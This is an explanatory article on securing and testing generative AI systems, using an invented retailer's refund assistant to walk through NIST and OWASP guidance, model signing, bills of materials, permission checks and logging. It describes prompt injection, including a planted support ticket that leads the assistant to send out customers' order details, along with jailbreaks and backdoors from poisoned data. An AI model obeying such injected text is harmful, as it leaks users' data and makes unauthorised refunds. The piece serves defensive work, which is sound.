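# Security controls and security testing for generative AI systems

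## What a generative AI system is made of and how it is attacked

A generative AI model is a program that produces text, images or other content resembling the data its developer trained it on. The most familiar kind, the large language model (LLM), takes in text and produces more text. Organisations rarely use a model alone; to answer customers or write code, they combine it with written instructions, document stores, links to other software, a web page and servers. The model and these other components make up a generative AI system. Its owners protect it with security controls, which are technical or organisational measures that prevent, detect or limit an attack, and they test whether those controls work.

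Much of this work, such as patching servers, predates generative AI. Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), write that AI systems inherit much of the risk of any other digital system. They also identify a difficulty peculiar to AI, which is that the line between code and data blurs and people operate the system in plain language.

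### A support assistant, part by part

In an invented example, an online retailer puts an assistant on its website to deal with late parcels and refunds. The retailer bought the assistant from a software company that sells it to shops. The company made it by downloading an LLM whose developer publishes its weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's behaviour) and fine-tuning it, which means training it further, on old support conversations.

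The assistant has a system prompt, a block of instructions that the application places before everything else in the model's input. Under these instructions, the model should be polite, discuss only orders, grant refunds up to $100, and pass larger claims to staff.

It also has retrieval, which means that the software fetches documents from a store and places them in the model's input before the model answers. The store holds the retailer's help pages and past customer tickets, since a good answer to an old ticket often fits a new question. Staff write the help pages, but anyone can submit a ticket through the contact form.

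Two tools connect the assistant to the retailer's other systems. The order-lookup tool takes an order number and returns the buyer's name, address, items and delivery status. The refund tool takes an order number and an amount and issues the refund. In this first version, the order-lookup tool accepts any valid number from anyone, and the $100 limit exists only as a sentence in the system prompt.

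Suppose a customer writes that a $38 kettle arrived broken. The application joins the system prompt, descriptions of the two tools, a few retrieved passages and the customer's message into one long text, and runs the model on it. The model outputs a request for an order lookup. Ordinary code runs the lookup, appends the result to the text and runs the model again, which now outputs a request for a $38 refund. The code pays the refund, and a final run of the model produces the reply shown on the web page. This assistant is a small example of an agent, a system in which a model chooses and carries out actions through tools over several steps.

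### Who controls which stage

Booth and colleagues divide the organisations involved into AI model producers, who develop models, AI system producers, who build software on them, and AI system acquirers, who take on the finished product or service. Here those are the model's developer, the software company and the retailer. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's current taxonomy of attacks on AI, notes that separate organisations often handle data collection, training, deployment and application development, and that this is more common for generative AI than for older predictive systems. One model may then underlie many products, which inherit its weaknesses.

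| Stage | In the support assistant | Who controls it | Attacks that enter here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Web text for the model; old support conversations for fine-tuning | Model producer; system producer for the conversations | Data poisoning |
| Training and fine-tuning | General training, then training on support work | Model producer, then system producer | Data poisoning, tampering with weights |
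| Integration | Downloaded model, libraries, system prompt, retrieval, tools | System producer | Malicious model file, vulnerable library |
| Release | Connection to live orders and payments; choice of permissions | System producer and acquirer | Excessive permissions, which later attacks exploit |
| Operation | Customers chat; new tickets enter the store | Acquirer, with the system producer if it hosts the service | Direct and indirect prompt injection, data leakage, unsafe output, tool misuse, theft of weights |
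| Update | New model version, new help pages, new tools | All three | Any of the above |

No single party sees the whole path. The retailer cannot inspect the model's training data, and the model's developer does not know that the refund tool exists. Booth and colleagues suggest an agreement that assigns each security practice to a party and states how that party will attest to it. Their guide covers development and integration but excludes deployment and operation, the stage at which most of the attacks in the table arrive. They also acknowledge a gap within the guide's scope. Developers can track versions of source code closely, but the final weights exist only after training and fine-tuning, and nobody can yet trace every step of the data collection and processing behind them.

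### The attacks along the path

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the attacker's goal and by what the attacker must control. An attacker may want to disrupt the service, make it produce wrong or hostile results, extract private information, or get past restrictions on what the system will produce. Some attacks require control over the training data, the model itself, or documents that the system reads while running, while others require only the ability to send it messages. The taxonomy covers only attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning, so it excludes attacks such as stealing an administrator password.

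The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, covers a wider range of risks in its current Top 10 for LLM Applications, published in August and based on input from hundreds of experts and thousands of recorded incidents (OWASP, 2026). SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection ranks first, followed by sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency, supply chain risks, and data and model poisoning. Unbounded consumption (use of the model without limits on volume or cost) is sixth and misinformation, which does not require an attacker, is seventh. The last three are hidden context exposure (the leak of system prompts and similar material), weaknesses in vectors and embeddings (the numerical form in which many retrieval systems index text), and improper output handling. A companion list for agents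 (OWASP, 2025) begins with goal hijacking, tool misuse, and identity and privilege abuse.

In **data poisoning**, the attacker controls part of the training data. Developers gather text from too many websites to vet each one, and some datasets are lists of web addresses. Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker may buy domains on such a list and replace the content they serve. The planted text can create a backdoor, a word or phrase that triggers behaviour the attacker chose, even if the poisoned share of the dataset is relatively small. An attacker can poison the support assistant more directly. The software company fine-tunes on old support conversations, so a person who sends the retailer hundreds of messages writes part of the training set.

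**Malicious model files and vulnerable libraries.** The weights of a downloaded model may contain a backdoor, and Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors survived both later fine-tuning and further safety training. Some file formats can also hold program code that runs when a server loads the model, which would give an attacker control of the server before any customer used the model. Inspecting stored files helps against hidden code but does little against a backdoor that consists only of numbers. The NIST taxonomy calls for new methods to deal with such backdoors.

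The assistant also depends on ordinary software libraries to run its web page and search index and to read PDF attachments. A flaw in one of these libraries can be as damaging as a flaw specific to AI.

**Prompt injection** is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct prompt injection, the user types this text, as when a customer of the retailer writes a message meant to override the $100 limit. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained or told it to refuse. A jailbroken support assistant might embarrass the retailer by writing something vile, without affecting any orders.

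In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in content that the system reads. For example, an attacker who never opens the chat window could file a ticket about a broken kettle and include instructions in its text. When another customer asks about a broken kettle weeks later, retrieval places the ticket in the model's input, and the model follows the instructions and sends that customer's order details to an outside web address. Vassilev and colleagues stress that the person harmed is often the system's legitimate user. OWASP's agent list gives a real case, EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made an AI assistant silently send data out.

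**Data leakage.** A model can leak private information from its training data or its input. Vassilev and colleagues report that a small fixed set of queries recovered more than 60 per cent of hidden prompts for certain pairings of model and dataset. Simple requests to repeat private information yielded email addresses at rates above 8 per cent for certain models, though the answers sometimes gave an address to the wrong person. In the support assistant, the old tickets contain names and complaints. If the software company keeps several retailers' tickets in one badly separated index, one shop's customers may receive information from another's tickets. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a guide from a sister project, treats that as a retrieval failure even when the model does not use the retrieved passage, because the data has already crossed the boundary between retailers.

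**Unsafe handling of output.** Model output becomes a security risk when other software uses it without checking it. If the retailer's web page inserts the reply unchecked, an attacker who can influence the reply can place a script in the customer's browser. Unchecked output on the server can let an attacker run code remotely, according to OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*. This risk ranked fifth in OWASP's 2025 list and now ranks tenth.

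**Misuse of tools.** The refund tool can lose money even when it works as its programmers intended. OWASP calls the underlying weakness excessive agency, which means that a system has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job requires. For example, an order lookup might return any order to any user. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* names ambiguous prompts, excess privilege and poisoned inputs among the causes of tool misuse, so an honest customer's unclear message could also trigger a wrong refund.

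**Theft of weights.** An intruder may copy the weights from storage or try to infer them from the model's answers to many queries. The second method has limits, and the attack on commercial LLMs that Vassilev and colleagues cite recovered only the models' internal width and a single layer. A thief can also train an imitation on the answers. OWASP classes this cloning under unbounded consumption because it depends on unrestricted querying. The support assistant's original weights are public, but the fine-tuned ones belong to the software company and may retain fragments of customers' conversations. Anyone with a copy can also take as long as they like to prepare attacks on it.

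The order of OWASP's list deserves some caution. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would miss the top ten if the ranking were based only on recorded incidents. OWASP argues that security teams work so hard to stop it that fewer successful attacks end up in public records, and so "the public count understates the risk". That may well be right, but the count would also be low if injection seldom benefited attackers. Excessive agency, which rose from sixth place to third, has firmer support. In OWASP's launch announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity calls it the risk on which expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly.

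### Why testing differs from ordinary software testing

An LLM receives instructions and data through one input. Vassilev and colleagues compare this with SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. Database programmers can send commands and values separately, but the support assistant's model receives the retailer's policy and a stranger's ticket in one run of text that doesn't separate instructions from data. This is a large part of why prompt injection is hard to fix completely.

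Any text that reaches the model could be an attack, so each route it can take needs its own test: the chat box, the help pages, the tickets and the results that tools return. The tools also need tests that bypass the model. OWASP AI Exchange recommends sending crafted requests directly to the layer that controls access to the tools, because a rule that exists only in a system prompt does not hold up against injection. The support assistant would fail this test because no limit applies to a direct request for a $900 refund.

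The same input can also give different outputs, because an LLM computes probabilities for the next fragment of text and the software usually uses them to pick one at random. If an attack works one time in twenty, a tester who tries it once has a 95 per cent chance of recording a pass. An attack that fails after a repair may also have failed by luck. OWASP AI Exchange therefore asks testers to repeat each test with the model version, prompts, tools and permissions that the live system uses, and to report rates instead of a single pass or fail. It also warns that resistance to one hostile message does not predict resistance over a long conversation.

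### The vocabulary of testing

A penetration test is an authorised, time-limited attempt to find and exploit vulnerabilities within an agreed scope. AI red teaming is adversarial testing of an AI system's behaviour, usually directed at a stated harm or attacker goal. Practitioners dispute whether it is a separate discipline. When testing the support assistant, a penetration tester might look for a way into the ticket database through the contact form, while a red team might try to get the assistant to issue an unauthorised refund. The two overlap, and one team may do both.

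Attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of targeted behaviours, for which an attack succeeds. For example, if testers try to elicit each of ten forbidden behaviours a hundred times and succeed five times with each, the rate is 5 per cent when measured by attempt and 100 per cent when measured by behaviour.

Three kinds of scanner examine a system's components before anyone sends it a prompt. Static analysis searches source code for vulnerabilities without running it, and could find that the web page displays replies unsafely. A dependency scanner compares a program's components with lists of known vulnerabilities, so it might flag an outdated PDF reader. A model-file scanner inspects a stored model for code that would run when the model is loaded.

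A runtime filter, often called a guardrail, checks a model's inputs or outputs while the system is in use. Adaptive attackers, who observe a defence and change their attack to defeat it, are the hardest for a filter to stop.

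## Security controls while the system is being built

Much of the security of the retailer's support assistant depends on the software company's work before customers use it. The company chooses which model to download, which staff can access the weights, and which old conversations to train on. It also writes the code that connects the model to orders and refunds. Booth and colleagues wrote their guide, NIST SP 800-218A, for this stage.

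### How the NIST profile works

SP 800-218A adapts the older Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) to AI models. NIST calls such an adaptation a community profile. Version 1.1 of the SSDF dates from February 2022 and applies to any software. NIST's project page, *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF*, sorts the practices into four groups: prepare the organisation (PO), protect the software (PS), produce well-secured software (PW) and respond to vulnerabilities (RV). A practice is a general aim, such as protecting code and data from tampering. Each practice contains tasks, the actions that serve that aim, so PS.1.3 is the third task under the first practice for protecting software.

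The profile has 48 tasks, of which six are new. One of the new tasks covers monitoring development environments, two cover protecting training data and weights, and three cover checking training data before use. Ten of the older tasks have no AI-specific advice, which is one reason Booth and colleagues tell readers to use the profile only together with the framework.

The profile gives every task a priority, with 21 rated high, 22 medium and five low. High-priority tasks are critically important to the security of AI model development compared with other tasks. Medium-priority tasks directly support that security, and low-priority tasks help but are generally no more important than most others.

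The profile lists recommendations (R), considerations (C) and notes (N) under its tasks. A recommendation is something an organisation should do, a consideration is something it should consider doing, and a note is background. For example, recommendation PS.1.1.R4 is to permit only indirect access to model weights, so that staff and programs send requests to a service that runs the model and never handle the files. Consideration PS.1.1.C1 is to think about preventing all human access to the weights. Use of the profile outside government is voluntary, and Booth and colleagues expect each organisation to adapt or omit items according to its own risks and costs.

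The profile was still in force when NIST last updated the project page, on 13 April 2026, but the framework it builds on is being revised. Booth, Ogata and colleagues (2025) released a draft revision, *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2*, for comment in December. NIST slides gave 31 March 2026 as the deadline for the final text, but two weeks later the project page still presented version 1.1 as final. The draft adds practice PO.6, on improving security processes over time, and PS.4, on updates that the producer has tested and that customers can preferably control. PS.4 would matter to the retailer, whose assistant may behave differently after a change of model, but the 2024 profile has no AI-specific advice for it.

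### Environments, data and weights

An intruder on a software company's training servers could copy the weights, alter them or slip text into the training data. Practice PO.5 aims to keep intruders out and to limit what they can reach from any one machine. Its task PO.5.1, which the profile rates high priority, is to separate and protect each development environment. Under this task, Booth and colleagues recommend giving people and programs only the access they need to training pipelines and model registries (the stores from which a company releases its model versions). They also recommend keeping sensitive data in approved locations and searching continuously for passwords and keys left in readable text. As an AI-specific consideration, they suggest isolating execution environments from each other "to the extent feasible". If a developer tries out new libraries on a laptop that cannot write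 to the registry, a malicious library on that laptop cannot replace the released model.

PO.5.3, one of the new tasks, calls for continuous monitoring of everything that hosts a model, its weights or its training data, with alerts when activity passes a risk threshold. An overnight download of the complete weights should trigger an alert. The thief may already have the file by then, so the alert is most useful to a company with staff on duty overnight who can cut the connection.

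PS.1 protects the files themselves. Booth and colleagues recommend storing weights apart from training data, and reward models apart from both, so that one stolen password exposes only one of the three. A reward model scores answers during training, so someone who can alter it can change what the main model learns without touching that model's weights. In a new task, PS.1.2, they add monitoring of the training data for unauthorised changes. They also suggest that companies consider keeping the data afterwards, since investigators may need it to find the cause of a flaw.

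For weights, recommendation PS.1.3.R4 lists further measures that a company should apply in proportion to its risk, and they stop different attacks:

- Encryption makes a copied file useless without the key, although a server has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and an intruder on that server may be able to read them.
- Hashes and signatures do nothing against copying, but they reveal changes.
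- Multi-party authorisation requires two or more people to approve an action such as exporting the weights, so one bribed or deceived employee cannot do it alone.
- An air-gapped environment has no connection to outside networks. This blocks remote theft and also makes it impossible to serve customers from there.

The software company doesn't need all of these controls. An air gap, for example, would be excessive for a refund assistant. Anyone can download the original weights, so the company only has to protect their integrity. The fine-tuned weights may contain fragments of customers' conversations, so it makes sense to encrypt them and tightly restrict access.

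### Signing a model

A model changes hands several times before it reaches a customer, and someone could swap the file at each handover. Task PS.2.1 recommends that producers supply cryptographic hashes or digital signatures for a model, its components and its documentation. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing even one weight produces a different string. A hash posted on the same download page as the model gives little protection on its own, because an intruder who replaces the file can also replace the hash. A digital signature ties the hash to a secret key or a verified identity, which the intruder would also have to steal.

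Google (2023) proposed using Sigstore and SLSA for AI models. Both were already used for ordinary software, Sigstore to sign it and SLSA to record how it was built. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free program that signs models of any format and size, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The signer runs one command on the model's folder, and the program hashes the files and produces a signature. According to OpenSSF, the signer can use a key pair, a self-signed certificate or Sigstore, which links the signature to an account the signer logs in to.

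To verify the model, the recipient runs a second command. In the example in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, this command takes the model, its signature, the expected signer's identity and the provider that vouches for that identity. The program recomputes the hashes, and the check fails if any signed file has changed or if someone else signed the model.

For the support assistant, the software company would run this check after downloading the model and before loading it. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the developer's signature no longer matches and the company has to sign the new version itself. Its servers can verify that second signature whenever they load the model, which would detect whether an intruder had replaced the file in storage. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the signing format, reports that NVIDIA is adopting it for its NGC catalogue of models.

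Verifying a model's signature confirms only that the files are the ones the signer signed. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) slightly overstates this when it describes the check as confirming that a model is exactly what its creators intended. If someone has poisoned the training data to plant a backdoor, the developer unknowingly signs the backdoored model and the signature still verifies. A fraudster can also sign an altered copy under an account with a similar name, and a recipient who checks against that identity by mistake will accept it.

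### Provenance and the AI bill of materials

Signatures link a file to a person or organisation but do not show what went into it. Under PS.3.2, Booth and colleagues recommend tracking the provenance of a model and everything derived from it, including the libraries, frameworks and pipelines that built it. They also recommend tracking which models were trained on sensitive data and deciding whether to restrict those models to people with access to that data. Without this restriction, an employee of the software company who is not allowed to read customers' conversations could try to extract them from its fine-tuned model.

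The task lists the software bill of materials (SBOM) as one way to keep such a record. An SBOM lists the components of a software package and how they relate to one another. In July the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners replaced the 2021 US baseline with *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Updates SBOM Minimum Elements, Replacing 2021 NTIA Guidance*, SBOM authors must now include every component, down to the components of components, and distinguish information they lack from information they are withholding.

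The new baseline applies to AI systems but has no AI-specific fields. Help Net Security's *CISA sets a new SBOM baseline* (2026) notes that an ordinary SBOM misses the model cards and data cards that describe how a developer built and trained a model. For those, CISA refers readers to a list that the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published in May. The list adds to the ordinary elements and groups them into seven clusters. The entries for the support assistant might look like this.

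| Cluster | Possible entries for the support assistant | Use to the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Who compiled the list, when, with what tool; a signature | Check the list's origin and age |
| System-level properties | The model, ticket store, order and refund tools; the data flows between them | Find out which outside services receive customer data |
| Models | Name, version, producer, hash, licence, known limitations, the model it descends from | Learn whether a flaw in the original model affects the fine-tuned one |
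| Dataset properties | The old support conversations, their origin and sensitivity | See that the weights may hold personal data |
| Infrastructure | Components that support or deploy the system | Trace flaws in the hosting software |
| Security properties | Encryption, access controls, defences against prompt injection, references to known vulnerabilities | Compare the supplier's claims with test results |
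| Key performance indicators | Measured performance | Notice a decline after an update |

A bill of materials is most useful when it is machine-readable. When a researcher announces a flaw in a library that reads PDF files, a software company can search its bills of materials and find within minutes which of its products contain that library, instead of asking each team. *Minimum Elements*, a developer's first proposal for the bill-of-materials scoring software sbomqs, lists the model and its datasets as separate components, typed as a machine-learning model and as data, and attaches the model card to the model. The same search works for a flawed base model, provided that whoever fine-tuned it recorded which base model they used.

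Help Net Security adds that the new signature field lets a recipient confirm that a list is genuine and unaltered, but the minimum elements do not cover full verification of its accuracy, so a signed list can still be wrong or incomplete. The working group calls its elements non-mandatory. IT-Administrator's *G7 fordert mehr Einblick in KI-Systeme* reports that the group also considers a bill of materials insufficient unless organisations connect it to security tools. A bill of materials helps defenders find affected systems, which then still have to be repaired.

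### Threat modelling and training data

Threat modelling means working out, before or during design, who might attack a system, how, and with what result. The profile rates the task, PW.1.1, as high priority. Booth and colleagues recommend including AI-specific threats, such as poisoned training data, malicious content in inputs and outputs, prompts that overload the service, theft of weights and misconfigured data pipelines. The software company would take each part of its design and ask what happens if an attacker controls it. When it reaches the model's output, it should notice that the output can trigger a refund and that only a sentence in the system prompt limits the amount. It can then move the limit into the refund tool's code.

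One item under this task, PW.1.1.C2, applies directly to that flaw. It suggests checking that the model is "not in a critical path to make significant security decisions without a human" to oversee it. This is only a consideration, but it may be the most valuable item in the profile for an agent that can spend money. PW.2.1 gives a second chance to catch the flaw, since it requires a qualified person who wasn't involved in the design to review it.

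Practice PW.3 is new and deals with data poisoning. Under PW.3.1, a company should analyse a dataset for signs of poisoning, bias, homogeneity and tampering before using it for training, fine-tuning or testing. Suggested methods include anomaly detection, filtering, fact-checking and manual exploration of the data. Under PW.3.2, the company should document the provenance of all data where known and record which data is of unknown origin. Under PW.3.3, it should add adversarial examples to the training and testing data so that the model learns to withstand them, and control how developers use those examples.

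Suppose one person sent the retailer 400 messages, all containing the same odd phrase followed by praise for a staff member who granted a large refund. A search for near-duplicates, or a count of messages by sender, would find them. An attacker who used 400 addresses and varied the wording would be much harder to catch, because each message would look like an ordinary complaint. Hashes don't help in either case, since the messages were hostile when they arrived and nobody changed them afterwards. As NIST's taxonomy of attacks notes, a backdoor may need only a small share of the data, so a filter that removes most of the poisoned data may still leave enough to create one.

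### Acquired models and the code around them

Few companies train a model from scratch, and the profile suggests under PW.4.1 that they consider using an existing one. Under PW.4.4, a high-priority task, Booth and colleagues recommend verifying the integrity, provenance and security of any models, datasets, reward models, adaptation layers and configuration parameters acquired from outside before using them. They also recommend scanning and thoroughly testing all of these for vulnerabilities and malicious content. An adaptation layer is a small set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves, and it should be checked as carefully as the model because it can carry the same backdoor.

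Some files run code when a server loads them. A company can prevent this more directly than by scanning if it uses a storage format that holds only numbers and leaves no place for code. The profile mentions safer formats in a consideration under PW.6.1, a low-priority task about build tools, but it places scanning for malicious content under high-priority tasks. The low rating applies to the whole task, not to file formats in particular. Even so, a company that worked through the profile strictly in order of priority would set up scanning before it considered a safer format.

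PW.5.1 covers the code that passes text into and out of the model. It recommends logging, analysing and validating all inputs and outputs, cleaning or dropping any with problems, and encoding inputs and outputs so that they cannot run as unauthorised code. Encoding works well against the hostile script in the retailer's chat window. The web page converts the characters that mark the start of a script into harmless equivalents, so the customer's browser displays the script as text.

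No comparable conversion exists for prompt injection, because the model receives instructions and data as one text. Validating the input can still catch some attempts, but validation works better on the output, where ordinary code can compare a requested refund with the price of the order and refuse anything larger. The logs this task requires will also contain names, addresses and complaints, so the company has to protect them like any other store of personal data.

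### Review and testing before release

Practices PW.7 and PW.8 check whether the earlier work succeeded. In PW.7, people and tools look for problems by reading the code. The profile does not distinguish between code written by people and code generated by AI, on the assumption that developers should check all of it before use. In PW.8, they look for problems by running the system. Booth and colleagues list unit testing, integration testing, penetration testing, red teaming, use case testing and adversarial testing as options. Unit tests examine one piece of code, such as the refund limit, while integration tests examine pieces working together.

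Under PW.8.2, a company should retest whenever it retrains a model or adds a data source. Connecting the assistant to a new collection of supplier manuals would call for a retest, even if the code and model weights stayed the same. The profile suggests automating these tests where possible, so that every change triggers them.

PW.7.2, the most ambitious recommendation in this group, is to scan all AI models for malware, vulnerabilities, backdoors and other security issues. This is practical for malware hidden in a file, but NIST's own taxonomy says backdoors that exist only in a model's weights require new methods. A company can therefore run a scan, record the task as complete and still know little about whether its model has a backdoor.

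### The place of automation

NIST expects software to carry out most of these controls. In task PO.3.1, it recommends planning automated toolchains, which are sets of tools that run one after another as developers build and change a system. Booth and colleagues write in the task's first note, PO.3.1.N1, "Ideally, automated toolchains will perform the vast majority of the work". They explain that AI development often involves more material than people could examine. They take a similar view of scanning after release, under the RV tasks.

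PO.3.1.N1 is a note, which the profile defines as neither a recommendation nor a consideration. The word "ideally" shows that it is worded as a hope about tools, and the profile cites no measurement of how many flaws they find or miss. The profile also requires a human reviewer alongside the automated processes (PW.2.1) and suggests human approval for security checks beyond a risk threshold (PO.4.1). PO.3.2 recommends verifying the security of the toolchain itself, because an attacker who controls the scanner can also control its results.

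The note is plausible if "work" means the number of operations. Verifying signatures, listing components and searching for exposed passwords are tasks with definite answers, and a computer can do them thousands of times a day. Deciding whether 400 complaints came from one attacker, or noticing that a refund limit exists only in a prompt, is a different sort of task. Such decisions may be a small share of the operations but carry a large share of the risk. Experiments are needed to measure how often scanners fail even at the tasks that suit them.

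### How much weight a standard can bear

Booth and colleagues drew on earlier NIST publications, public comments and a January 2024 workshop of model developers, researchers and security practitioners. The G7 list came out of months of meetings among government experts. These consultations are good evidence of what informed people consider necessary, and their agreement carries some weight when they come from organisations with different interests. They do not show whether companies that follow the advice suffer fewer attacks. NIST writes that the framework's practices "should help" to reduce vulnerabilities, which is only a reasonable expectation.

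The profile also does not specify how to carry out its advice. The general framework includes implementation examples, which are one-sentence suggestions for accomplishing a task, but the profile adds none for AI, and in 2024 NIST was only considering a column for them. One company could meet PW.3.1 by searching its training data for a few forbidden words, and another by tracing every document to its source. Both could tell a customer that they analyse their data for poisoning. A retailer comparing two suppliers should therefore ask what each one did, on which data and with what result. Records kept under PO.3.3 can help answer these questions, because companies following it configure their tools to document the work, for example with attestations of where a training dataset came from.

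A smaller weakness is that the profile is dated. It refers to OWASP's 2023 list of LLM risks, which OWASP has since replaced, and its examples of threats under PW.1.1 do not include an agent that misuses its tools. A larger weakness is that the profile excludes deployment. A software company could follow every task in the profile and hand over a carefully built assistant, and the retailer could then connect it to live payments with permission to refund any order in the shop's history.

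## Security controls in deployment and maintenance

Once the retailer connects the assistant to its live shop, strangers can send it hostile text. Because this text may sometimes lead the model to make a bad request, most controls on a running system restrict what such a request can do. Official guidance lists most of these controls but gives no failure rates, so an operator has to find their weak points by tracing an attack through each one.

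### Permission checks around tools and documents

Authorisation means deciding whether a particular person may do a particular thing. In the support assistant, ordinary software between the model and the tools should make that decision. When a customer logs in, the website opens a session that records who she is. If the model then requests a lookup of order 5512, the software takes her identity from the session and rejects the request if the order isn't hers. For a refund, it also checks the amount against the price paid and the $100 limit. A prompt injection can still make the model request a stranger's address or a $900 refund, but the software will reject either request.

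This check gives no protection if the model supplies the customer's identity along with the order number, because an attacker who controls the model's output then controls the identity too. The rule may also be incomplete. A limit of $100 per request allows ten refunds of $90, so the software has to add up earlier refunds on the same order. An attack that uses the victim's own rights is harder to stop. If a poisoned ticket makes the assistant look up the orders of the customer who is chatting and send them to an outsider, the check allows the lookup because she is entitled to make it, so another control has to keep the data from leaving.

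Least privilege means giving each component only the access its job requires. This limits the damage any request can do, including one that a faulty check lets through. Provision 2.6 of the UK government's *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) requires developers and operators to limit an AI system's permissions on other systems to what its function requires, and to assess the risk of those permissions. The refund tool could hold a payment credential that can only return money to the card used for the purchase, and only for orders from the past 60 days. The lookup tool could leave out the customer's home address, which is rarely needed to answer a question about a late parcel.

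Permissions tend to grow, for example when someone widens the credential to settle an urgent case and nobody narrows it afterwards. Two narrow tools can also be dangerous together. If the retailer later adds a tool that sends e-mail, a hijacked model can read an order with one tool and e-mail it to an attacker with the other. The UK Code has developers and operators repeat their threat modelling for every new setting or configuration option (3.1.1), and that would be the time to notice the combination.

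Retrieval needs its own permission check. Each passage in the index carries a label showing who may read it, and the software excludes passages the user may not read before any text reaches the model. This stops the assistant from leaking one customer's ticket to another. Instructing the model not to reveal a passage is much weaker, since a prompt injection may override the instruction. The labels can be wrong or out of date, and a stored summary of restricted tickets may have no label.

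If the retailer applies the rule strictly, the search loses nearly all the old tickets, because no customer has a right to read another customer's ticket. Staff could instead rewrite solved cases as help pages without names. This takes work, but it largely prevents instructions in one customer's ticket from reaching another customer's chat. It doesn't protect against hostile text in documents that everyone may read, such as product reviews.

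### Limits on output, code and volume

Encoding, which turns a script in the model's reply into harmless text, has to suit where the output goes. Text that is safe on a web page can still do damage in a database query or a spreadsheet. Encoding also leaves ordinary links and images working. If a hijacked model's reply includes an image from an outside server, and the image's address contains a retail customer's order details, the browser sends those details to that server when it fetches the image. The retailer can prevent this by having its page load images only from its own servers.

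A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts a program's access to files, networks and computing time. The assistant's PDF reader belongs in one because it opens files from strangers. If an attachment exploits a flaw in the reader, the attacker controls a process that can read only that document and has no network access. This protection fails if someone has made an opening in the sandbox for convenience or if the sandbox software has a flaw. A sandbox also cannot prevent misuse of a tool that is meant to act on the outside world, such as one that issues refunds, because fraudulent refunds use the same approved payment connection as legitimate ones.

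Rate limits cap how often someone can use the system. They slow attempts to clone a model through its answers or run up the retailer's bill, and they reduce the number of injection attempts an attacker can make. An attack that works one time in twenty has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in twenty tries, but only a 14 per cent chance in three. The UK Code requires developers who offer outside access to a model through an API (an interface for other software) to apply controls against attacks through the API, and gives rate limits as its example (6.2).

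An attacker with ten accounts and three tries on each again has a 79 per cent chance of success. Per-customer limits do not stop indirect injection, because the attack is repeated whenever an innocent customer asks about the product in a poisoned ticket. The retailer therefore also needs overall limits, such as a cap on how much the assistant may refund across all customers in a day.

### Human approval, filters and logs

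The retailer's policy requires staff to approve refunds above $100. To enforce it, the software holds the request, shows an employee the order, the amount and the receiving card, and pays exactly that refund if the employee approves, so a hijacked model can't make a large payment on its own. The details should come straight from the order system, because a summary written by the model may repeat the attacker's false claims. Under the UK Code, organisations that rely on human oversight to reduce a risk have to build, verify and maintain the technical measures that make it work (4.3).

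Approval can become routine. A reviewer who handles 300 requests in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each, and after weeks of honest claims she will probably read less closely. An attacker can also avoid her review by asking for $95, which is below the approval threshold. At a NIST workshop on AI incidents, participants warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

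A runtime filter compares text with known attack patterns, or uses a second model to score how suspicious the text looks. The retailer could filter customers' messages, retrieved passages and tool results before they reach the model, and check replies for card numbers or other people's names before sending them. Filters can stop familiar injections and jailbreaks cheaply, but they miss some attacks and flag some honest messages. Suppose customers send 10,000 messages a day, of which ten are attacks, and the filter catches nine of the ten but also flags 1 per cent of the honest messages. It would raise about 109 alerts a day, of which about 100 would be false. If it blocks flagged messages automatically, those 100 honest messages would be refused. Making the filter less sensitive would let more attacks through, and even without that change, an attacker who can probe the filter will get more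 than one attack in ten past it.

Logging can shorten an attack and help investigators reconstruct it, though it prevents nothing by itself. Under task RV.1.1, Booth and colleagues recommend using records of a model's inputs and outputs to detect possible security and performance problems. For the support assistant, the log should record the user, the model version, the retrieved passages, each tool request and the result of each permission check. If it held only the visible chat, investigators could see that the assistant leaked an address but not which ticket contained the instruction to leak it. An intruder may also try to erase the evidence, so the assistant's servers should be able to add log entries but not change or delete existing ones.

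The UK Code requires operators to log system and user actions (12.1) but only recommends that they analyse those logs (12.2), so an operator could meet the requirement without ever reviewing them. Logging practice for AI systems is also unsettled. MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to examine how logging should change, which could lead to updates to its log-management guide, SP 800-92, on model life-cycle events, provenance and forensic evidence.

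### The Agent Control Standard

A software company usually writes permission checks, approval rules and logging separately for each agent framework, the toolkit on which it builds an agent. If it changes framework, it may have to write them again and may forget one. In September 2026 OWASP announced the *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, which is meant to reduce this work. It defines how agent platforms expose middleware hooks and how safety policies act through them. A hook is a point where the platform pauses and lets other software inspect or stop the agent's next step. The policies are declarative, meaning they state a rule and leave its enforcement to the platform.

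In the support assistant, a hook could run just before each tool call. A policy could require staff approval for refunds above $100, and the platform would hold any matching request. OWASP intends such policies to be portable across frameworks, so the software company could keep the rule when it replaced the framework.

The standard makes rules easier to enforce, but people still have to write good ones. If a policy doesn't add up earlier refunds, it will have that flaw on every platform. The policy also doesn't apply when other software calls a tool without passing through a hook, so the refund tool should keep its own checks even after the company adopts the standard.

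### Testing and disclosure after release

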